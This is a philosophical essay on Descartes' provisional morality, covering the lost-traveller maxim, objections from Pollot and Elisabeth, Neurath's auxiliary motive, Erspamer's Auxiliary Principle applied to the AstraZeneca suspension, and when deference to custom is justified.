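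Walking straight is also harder than Descartes' story suggests. In *Walking Straight into Circles* (2009), Jan Souman and colleagues asked six people to walk as straight as they could for several hours through a large, flat forest in Germany, and tracked them by GPS. Four of them walked under cloud, and all four went in circles, three of them repeatedly crossing their own path without noticing. The other two kept an almost straight course once the sun came out. Blindfolded walkers in an open field often went in circles less than 20 metres across. A resolute traveller can therefore still get nowhere unless he keeps looking for the sun or a landmark to correct his course.

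The arithmetic justifies firmness only as a way of getting out of the forest, and cannot show that firmness is good in itself. Alanen and Svensson argue in *Descartes on Virtue* that Descartes' idea of virtue requires a commitment to one's best judgment regardless of the results. Someone who followed his best judgment only because it usually served his other ends would give it up if a less careful procedure served them better. This reading fits the later ethics, in which Descartes defined virtue as a resolution of the will. In 1637, however, he had defended the traveller's firmness by its probable outcome.

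### Firmness and stubbornness

Early in 1638 Descartes received objections to the *Discourse*, probably from Alphonse Pollot, an officer in Dutch service. They appear in *Selected Correspondence of Descartes* (2013). Pollot thought the second maxim dangerous, because if an opinion is false or bad, following it steadily only takes us further into error or vice.

Descartes replied that spring that he would deserve the criticism if he had told people to persist in doubtful judgments, but he had told them to act resolutely while their judgment remained undecided. He argued that error occurs only in the intellect, which stays free during the action and still regards what is doubtful as doubtful. He claimed to have placed the virtue of resolution "between its two contrary vices, indecision and obstinacy".

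This answers Pollot's objection about error but not his objection about vice. A judge who firmly sends a prisoner to the gallows while doubting his guilt has not deceived himself, but he may have killed an innocent man. Descartes later made a similar concession in a letter to Elisabeth of August 1645, quoted by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where he warned that good intentions without understanding "can carry us to evil courses" that we mistake for good ones. Two years later he told Queen Christina that our vigour in doing what we think good must come from knowing we have examined the matter as well as we can, not from stubbornness. Resolution is thus a virtue only in someone who has inquired first, so it does not excuse the judge if he could have heard another witness.

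Descartes also needed to say when someone should reopen a decision, and his two statements on this do not quite agree. The traveller in the *Discourse* should not change direction for slight reasons, which implies that he may do so for weighty ones. In the Second Replies, Descartes says we should keep to our choice as long as no reasons can be brought against it, which, read literally, would let any reason unsettle it. The rule in the *Discourse* is better, since there is nearly always some reason against a choice. The account of irresolution suggests that the reason should also be new. A traveller who was already afraid of choosing badly when he set out has no new reason to change direction when the same fear returns an hour later.

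Ramond (2009), in *Pourquoi Descartes se défiait-il des promesses?*, finds a contradiction between this firmness and the distrust of promises in the first maxim. Descartes refuses to give up any of his freedom by promising, then immediately praises a traveller who, in Ramond's view, is keeping a promise to himself. Ramond concludes that the first maxim always permits a change of direction and the second always forbids it. He also finds a promise in the refusal to promise, since Descartes explains it by saying that he "promised himself" (*je me promettais*) to improve his judgment.

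The second maxim allows some changes, however, because of the clause about slight reasons. A promise normally gives someone else a claim on us, which may last after our reasons have gone. The traveller owes no one a journey north, so if he meets a forester who points south, he can turn round without wronging anyone. The phrase *je me promettais* is also weak evidence, since in French it can mean "I expected" or "I hoped". Ramond's stronger point is that keeping promises is among the most common and respected customs, so Descartes departs from custom in the very maxim that tells him to follow it.

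### Elisabeth on knowledge and regret

Elisabeth questioned the second benefit Descartes claimed for firmness, freedom from regret. In her letter of 13 September 1645, translated by Early Modern Texts, she observed that events often surprise rulers and leave them no time to find out what would be best, so they do things they later repent, however virtuous they are. She argued that choosing well among all the goods in an active life would require knowing them perfectly, which would take infinite knowledge. She expected Descartes to reply that a person can be satisfied if his conscience tells him he took every precaution. But when things have gone wrong, she wrote, he will keep changing his mind about what he still ought to have considered.

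Descartes replied on 6 October that we don't need infinite knowledge to avoid regret. One has no reason to repent, he wrote, if one did what one judged best "at the time that one had to be resolved to act", even if one later sees, after thinking it over at leisure, that it was a mistake. One would have more reason to repent of having acted against one's conscience, even if the result turned out better than expected. He reasoned that we answer only for our thoughts, and that human beings do not know everything or judge as well in a hurry as when they have plenty of time.

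This is a good argument about when we deserve blame, but Elisabeth had described what people feel, and someone may agree that he has nothing to reproach himself with and still lie awake. She raised a deeper difficulty in her letter of 30 September. To profit from Descartes' advice, she wrote, we would have to know all our passions and prejudices, most of which are imperceptible. If so, a ruler cannot be sure that he judged as well as he could, since a prejudice he didn't notice may have determined his judgment. This also counts against Brassfield's reading, because "this is my best judgment" is then less certain than it sounds.

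In article 49, Descartes says we always feel regret or repentance when we discover that a resolution rested on a false opinion, which seems to contradict the letter of 6 October. Brassfield reconciles the two by noting that article 49 concerns opinions influenced by passions to which the will had already given in. Someone who discovers such an error may repent of having used his will badly, rather than of the false opinion. This makes Descartes consistent but offers less comfort than he promised, since someone unsure whether a passion influenced him can't tell whether he has reason to repent.

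The third maxim is supposed to help here by teaching us to regard whatever we fail to achieve after doing our best as absolutely impossible for us. Pollot called this a fiction that people use to soothe and deceive themselves. He wrote that a philosopher who has reasons to disregard something possible should do so without pretending that it is impossible. He added that nobody with common sense would believe that only his thoughts are in his power.

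Descartes replied that it was no fiction to say that only our thoughts are entirely in our power. By "thoughts" he meant everything the soul does, including seeing, hearing and deciding to move one way rather than another. What belongs to the body alone happens in a man, and strictly speaking he does not do it. Descartes added that he had not denied that we have some power over external things, only that we have complete power over them.

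Pollot's charge of pretence still has some force against using the maxim to prevent regret. Suppose a traveller walks north for a day, then learns that a road ran 500 metres south of where he started. He could have walked south, and he is deceiving himself if he thinks otherwise. But he could not have known about the road. The letter of 6 October rightly bases the consolation on his ignorance, not on the pretence that he had no choice.

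### Whether the maxim asks for belief

Descartes says that the intellect continues to regard doubtful opinions as doubtful, which raises the question of what it means to treat one as "most true and certain" in practice. Many philosophers now distinguish believing a proposition from accepting it, which means using it as a premise for action whether or not one believes it. A hiker can accept that it will rain for the purpose of packing, even if she thinks a dry day more likely, but she can't choose to believe it will rain just because the belief would be convenient.

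Kadlac (2007), in *Acceptance, Belief, and Descartes's Provisional Morality*, argues that Descartes believed in the goodness of his provisional morality and did not merely accept its maxims. He argues against a reading he draws from Gail Fine, who compares Descartes with Sextus Empiricus. Sextus suspended judgment about what is true and relied on separate standards for action, and Fine writes that Descartes' doubt likewise concerns the search for truth and not action. On that reading, Descartes could live by the maxims without holding them true. Kadlac thinks Descartes remained committed to their truth even during his most strenuous doubts. He uses religion as an example, since keeping one's faith seems to involve believing that it is true, and a proof that it was false would require a change in how one lived.

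His conclusion is persuasive about the maxims. Descartes says he set them apart before he began to doubt, and he calls it "a most certain truth" that we must follow the most probable opinion when we cannot discover the truest. It would be odd to write this about rules he accepted without believing. But the second maxim also applies to particular opinions, such as that the way out lies to the north, and the letter of 1638 suggests that we only accept these. The traveller believes in the rule he is following, but only accepts that north is the way out. The remedy in article 170 has the same structure, since we are to believe that we do our duty when we follow our best judgment, even though that judgment may be poor.

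This division also helps with a worry raised in *Toward a Virtue of Irresolution*, which argues that the ways people get themselves to act with certainty on uncertain judgments threaten the happiness Descartes wanted for them. A person who had to talk himself into believing a doubtful opinion would find it hard to keep looking for a better one. He avoids that conflict if he accepts the opinion without believing it, but this may be hard to sustain. After three hours of walking north as though it were certainly the way out, the traveller may come to think that it is, and he will then see a sign that ought to turn him back as only a slight reason to change direction.

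## Using the rules where certainty never comes

Descartes adopted his rules while he looked for something better, and he expected a perfect ethics to come after all the other sciences. If it never comes, people will still have to act on doubtful opinions, so they will still need the second maxim. The third and fourth still make sense as long as inquiry can improve our opinions, even if it never makes them certain. The first maxim is harder to justify. Descartes borrowed other people's opinions only because he meant to examine them, and someone who can never finish doing so will always live by some opinions he hasn't examined.

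Uncertainty can also be deeper than in Descartes' forest. Someone who rolls a die can list six outcomes and give each a chance of one in six. Under deep uncertainty, people cannot list the outcomes or cannot give them defensible probabilities. A government that licenses a new chemical may be unable to do either.

Descartes had no such concept, and he attached no numbers to the word "probable". Pascal and Fermat began to develop a mathematical theory of chance in 1654, four years after his death. When Descartes wrote of seeing no difference in probability between opinions, he did not separate two situations that later theorists distinguish. In the first, two options are equally good, so any small advantage should decide between them. In the second, we know too little to compare the options, and a small advantage may not be enough to decide. For example, taking a penny off the price of one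 of two untested drugs need not make it the better choice.

### Neurath's lost wanderers

Otto Neurath (1882–1945) was an Austrian economist and philosopher who later became a leading member of the Vienna Circle, a group that wanted philosophy to follow the standards of science. In January 1913 he gave a lecture in Vienna called "The Lost Wanderers of Descartes and the Auxiliary Motive". He agreed with Descartes that the travellers should pick a direction and keep walking, but thought that theory also needs provisional rules, whereas Descartes believed that only action does.

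Poettinger (2017) sets out his reasons in *The Uses of Rationality*. Our beliefs form a net of connected propositions, much of which we owe to education and other people. We can replace one or a few of these propositions by reasoning, but never all of them, and a lifetime would be too short to try. We may also face two complete systems of thought, both free of logical faults, and then nothing inside either system gives us grounds to choose between them.

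In another essay of the same year, Neurath first used his famous image of sailors who must rebuild their ship at sea. When they take out a beam they must replace it at once, while the rest of the ship keeps them afloat. Unlike Descartes, who had somewhere else to live while he pulled down his house, the sailors have nowhere else to go. Descartes could reply that he did not need to examine his beliefs one by one, because he could doubt them all together by doubting their sources. But Neurath seems to have the better argument, because Descartes still reasoned in a language, and by standards of proof, that he had learned from others, and he could not examine these without using them.

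When reasoning leaves more than one option, Neurath thought we need an auxiliary motive to choose between them. Erspamer (2024), in *The Political Leeway in Policymaking*, quotes his condition that it must have "nothing to do with the concrete aims in question". Its purest form is drawing lots. People have also settled such choices by omens, oracles, horoscopes, instinct, tradition, majority vote and the advice of the powerful. Unlike most people who consult an oracle, people who draw lots know that the result tells them nothing about which option is better.

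Neurath illustrated the difference with four travellers lost in Descartes' forest. One follows his instinct and another follows an omen. The third weighs all the arguments, doesn't notice that his premises are inadequate, and sets off in the direction he believes he has proved right. The fourth thinks as well as he can, admits that he cannot tell, and draws lots. Neurath supposed that all four have the same chance of getting out, but he thought a lover of truth would approve most of the fourth and least of the third.

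Neurath called the third traveller's fault pseudorationalism, the pretence, often sincere, that reasons alone have decided a question when they have not. In *Philosophical Papers, 1913–1946* (1983), he wrote that the chief triumph of rationalism was "the clear recognition of the limits of actual insights". Even if the third traveller is as likely to escape as the fourth, his fault matters once they learn something on the way. He believes he has an argument for going north, so he will need strong evidence to turn round. The fourth knows he has no such argument, so a weak sign of a road to the south should be enough for him, unless turning round has serious drawbacks.

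Philosophers had long discussed choices between equal options through the story of Buridan's ass, which starves between two identical piles of hay. According to Stöltzner (2001), in *An Auxiliary Motive for Buridan's Ass*, Neurath departed from that tradition by extending the problem to science and by asking how a society could use auxiliary motives. Neurath also took into account that someone who keeps looking for a decisive reason where none exists wastes time and resources. Stöltzner's other essay, *Otto Neurath 1913–1915* (2001), gives the wave and particle theories of light as an example, because the two often seemed equally probable from the seventeenth to the nineteenth century.

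The example also shows how choosing a theory differs from choosing an action. A physicist in 1800 could have flipped a coin to decide which theory to work on, but the result would not have made that theory more credible. Physicists as a group did not have to choose, since some could develop the wave theory while others developed the particle theory. In 1850 Léon Foucault found that light travels more slowly in water than in air, as only the wave theory had predicted. By contrast, a town that has to build a bridge at one of two sites cannot try both and wait to see which is better.

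### Two policies and an open lot

Suppose a city has money to make forty dangerous junctions safer by installing either a raised crossing or a speed camera at each. The two options cost the same. Earlier trials suggest that crossings prevent between 5 and 20 per cent of injuries, and cameras between 4 and 21 per cent. A better study would take three years, and people would go on getting hurt in the meantime.

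An official who feels he must give a reason could search the trials until he finds a difference. Perhaps cameras did slightly better in towns with cold winters, and this city has cold winters. If nobody had reason to think winter mattered before he looked, he has invented an argument. The council will then install forty cameras, tell those who wanted crossings that the evidence was against them, and see little reason to check the results.

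The council could instead publish the evidence, admit that it cannot rank the two measures, and draw lots in public. Better still, it could assign the measures to junctions by lot, with twenty getting crossings and twenty getting cameras. After a few years it could compare injuries fairly, because chance had decided which junctions got which measure. Descartes' second maxim would apply in the meantime, because the council would learn nothing if it began swapping cameras for crossings after the first accident.

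Drawing lots is appropriate only if the council has already considered everything it cares about. Crossings and cameras may prevent the same number of injuries, but if crossings mainly protect pedestrians and cameras mainly protect drivers, the council should decide whom it most wants to protect rather than use a lottery to avoid the question. Neurath himself conceded that lotteries lack political legitimacy. Erspamer reports that Neurath wanted people with local knowledge to negotiate over which auxiliary motive to use.

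### The Auxiliary Principle

Erspamer has turned Neurath's idea into a rule for governments, which she calls the Auxiliary Principle. Because some uncertainty always remains, decision-makers should "acknowledge the political leeway involved in their final decision". This leeway is the choice that remains after they have used all the evidence and calculation they can, and they make it according to their views about how society should distribute power and resources. A government reforming pensions can estimate what workers will need and what that will cost, but it must also decide how to share the risks between more and less vulnerable people and how much political power workers should have. Erspamer wants decision-makers to acknowledge this choice publicly, so that citizens can argue about it and know whom to hold responsible.

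She mainly criticizes a simple kind of cost-benefit analysis, in which officials put a monetary value on each option's expected effects and recommend the option with the highest total. She accepts that a government following her principle might choose the same policy, but it could not claim that the calculation left it no choice.

Erspamer applies this to AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine. In March 2021 several European countries suspended it after a few people developed blood clots. The European Medicines Agency found the vaccine safe and effective on 18 March, and three weeks later concluded that unusual clots were a very rare side effect. Britain carried on vaccinating, and its defenders said that science was driving the policy, but within weeks it advised against the vaccine for young people. Erspamer doesn't argue that Britain was wrong to carry on, but she thinks policymakers should have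 said that their priority was to keep total deaths down in the short and medium term, and that this was a social judgement. Another government might have cared more about public trust in vaccines, and experts disagreed about whether moving slowly would protect that trust or damage it.

Some of the countries that suspended the vaccine invoked the precautionary principle. Under the version governments agreed on in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Erspamer points out that this leaves open how serious a threat must be. If officials may decide that themselves, they can invoke the principle whenever it suits them, and if any conceivable catastrophe counts, the principle applies to nearly everything, including the precautions. It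 also gives no guidance when two serious risks conflict, as when fear of clots was a reason to stop vaccinating and fear of Covid-19 was a reason to vaccinate faster. Someone has to decide which danger comes first, and Erspamer thinks governments should acknowledge that this decision is political before they appeal to precaution. They may still use the principle in particular cases, and she suggests it might serve as an auxiliary motive.

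Erspamer raises the objection that governments have been slow to act on climate change, and that talk of political leeway could give them another excuse. She replies that we can learn little from science about what to do about climate change, and that her principle could help people demand different priorities. Her reply is right about the choice between, for example, a carbon tax and a ban on new coal plants. But a minister who wants to do nothing can also appeal to leeway, and the principle gives no way to measure how much leeway there is. Governments would also need to say which questions the evidence has settled. Erspamer admits, too, that acknowledgement could have no effect unless political and scientific practice also changed, and officials might just add the same sentence to every announcement.

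The principle also differs from Neurath's proposal more than its name suggests. Drawing lots has nothing to do with our aims, but protecting poor pensioners is an aim, and people can argue well or badly for it. Choosing on that basis goes beyond reason only if reason consists of evidence and logic alone, as Neurath assumed. Neither idea comes from Descartes, who was describing how one man should live, not proposing a theory of public policy.

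### Provisional rules for good

Zdrenka asks whether a provisional ethics may be the only kind we will ever have. He uses the Polish word *prowizorka* for a shaky, poorly made stopgap that often lasts surprisingly well. Montaigne thought human beings too changeable for anyone to form a steady judgement of them. Zdrenka suggests that Montaigne would have stopped at Descartes' provisional rules and kept adjusting them, without hoping for a finished system. He offers this as his own thesis rather than as history, since Montaigne died before Descartes was born.

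Zdrenka's example is Montaigne's story of a widow who found that she was pregnant and did not know how. Her priest announced in church that she would forgive the man responsible, and marry him if he wished. A farm labourer then confessed that he had found her in a drunken sleep and had sex with her without waking her, and they married. Zdrenka treats the pregnancy as the moral problem and the marriage as an improvised solution that broke several rules and worked. But the labourer had raped her, and the marriage did not put that right. Zdrenka concedes that some stopgaps turn out badly and that his reading seems to judge actions by their results. He answers that Montaigne would probably have relied on the virtue of the person improvising, but that offers little reassurance in a case like this.

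The German philosopher Odo Marquard (1928–2015) had a more definite argument for living by provisional rules. Keller (2015), in *Philosophisch-politische Sympraxis aus dem Geiste liberalkonservativer Skepsis*, connects it with the old saying that art is long and life is short. In theory we can examine a question for ever, but in life we have to act before we finish, so we have to start from the customs we already have. Marquard's ally Hermann Lübbe wrote that traditions hold because we cannot do without them, not because anyone has proved them right. Both men accepted changes to customs, but only in detail, and put the burden of proof on whoever wanted the change.

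Marquard was arguing against discourse ethics, the theory of Jürgen Habermas and Karl-Otto Apel that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in free discussion. He accused them of extending methodical doubt to conduct, so that every custom would be forbidden until a discussion had justified it. *Learn to swim! Epilogue with Blumenbergem* (2015) notes the irony that Descartes' provisional morality is then used against the search for indubitable foundations. Keller warns that both sides of this quarrel preferred polemic and simplification to fair argument, so Marquard's account of his opponents should be read with some caution.

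Marquard is right that nobody lives long enough to examine every custom, but we do have time to examine some, and occasionally many. His argument shows that we must begin with customs, and it gives some reason to change them gradually. It doesn't show that the burden of proof always falls on the person who wants a change. If a custom does obvious harm, those who want to keep it should have to justify it too. Descartes only partly supports Marquard. In Part Two of the *Discourse* he wrote that a private person should not try to reform a state from its foundations, but he later advised Elisabeth to examine customs in detail.

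### Deferring to custom in three cases

Vance Morgan's charge that the first maxim is unreflective conformism becomes more serious if the rules are permanent. Following other people's opinions for a few years may do little harm, but doing so for a lifetime could leave a person with no judgement of his own. Francis Coolidge went further in 1991, arguing that the provisional code as a whole is insufficient. The first maxim does require some reflection, since Descartes had to work out which of his neighbours were sensible, but whether that is enough depends on the custom being followed.

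Suppose nobody in a mountain village builds on a certain meadow. Avalanches have crossed it several times in three centuries, and after each one the villagers moved their houses further back. A newcomer who knows nothing about snow should build where they do. He has good evidence at second hand, because the villagers would have noticed if their custom was wrong and had strong reason to correct it. This is the best reply to Morgan, who could object that the newcomer is obeying without understanding. The newcomer should still ask how the custom arose. If someone has since cut down the forest above the village, the villagers' past experience may no longer be a reliable guide to where it is safe to build.

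In a colony whose laws permit slavery, the colonists whom everyone considers sensible might disagree only about how harshly to treat slaves. The most moderate opinion among them would then be that masters should be mild. The enslaved people know best what is wrong with the custom, but nobody counts them among the sensible and they have no power to change it, so even if the custom lasts for centuries, its age is not evidence in its favour.

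A defender of Descartes could answer that he meant to examine borrowed opinions, and that his rule of 1645 told each person to use his own mind. This is the best reply, but it relies on his other rules and leaves the first maxim as bad a guide as before. It also doesn't help anyone enslaved while he is still thinking. A better rule of deference would require him to listen to the people harmed by a custom before he treats it as tried. He also wouldn't need to settle any philosophical question before refusing to buy a slave, because doubt about whether he may own a person is already a strong reason not to.

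The third case is a situation too new for anyone to have a custom for it. The countries deciding about the AstraZeneca vaccine had long-established ways of testing medicines, but no settled practice for weighing a very rare and sometimes fatal side effect against a pandemic. The first maxim gives little help here, and if it were the only one, a critic could fairly call the code incomplete. Descartes' best reply is that the second maxim applies when the first gives no guidance. Even without a custom that settles what to do, we can also follow customs about how to decide, such as publishing the evidence and naming who is responsible.

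Descartes' preference for moderate opinions suggests a rule he did not state, that we should choose whatever we can most easily undo. A short suspension of the vaccine seemed to fit this rule because a government could lift it within days, but its effects were irreversible for anyone who caught Covid-19 while waiting for a dose.
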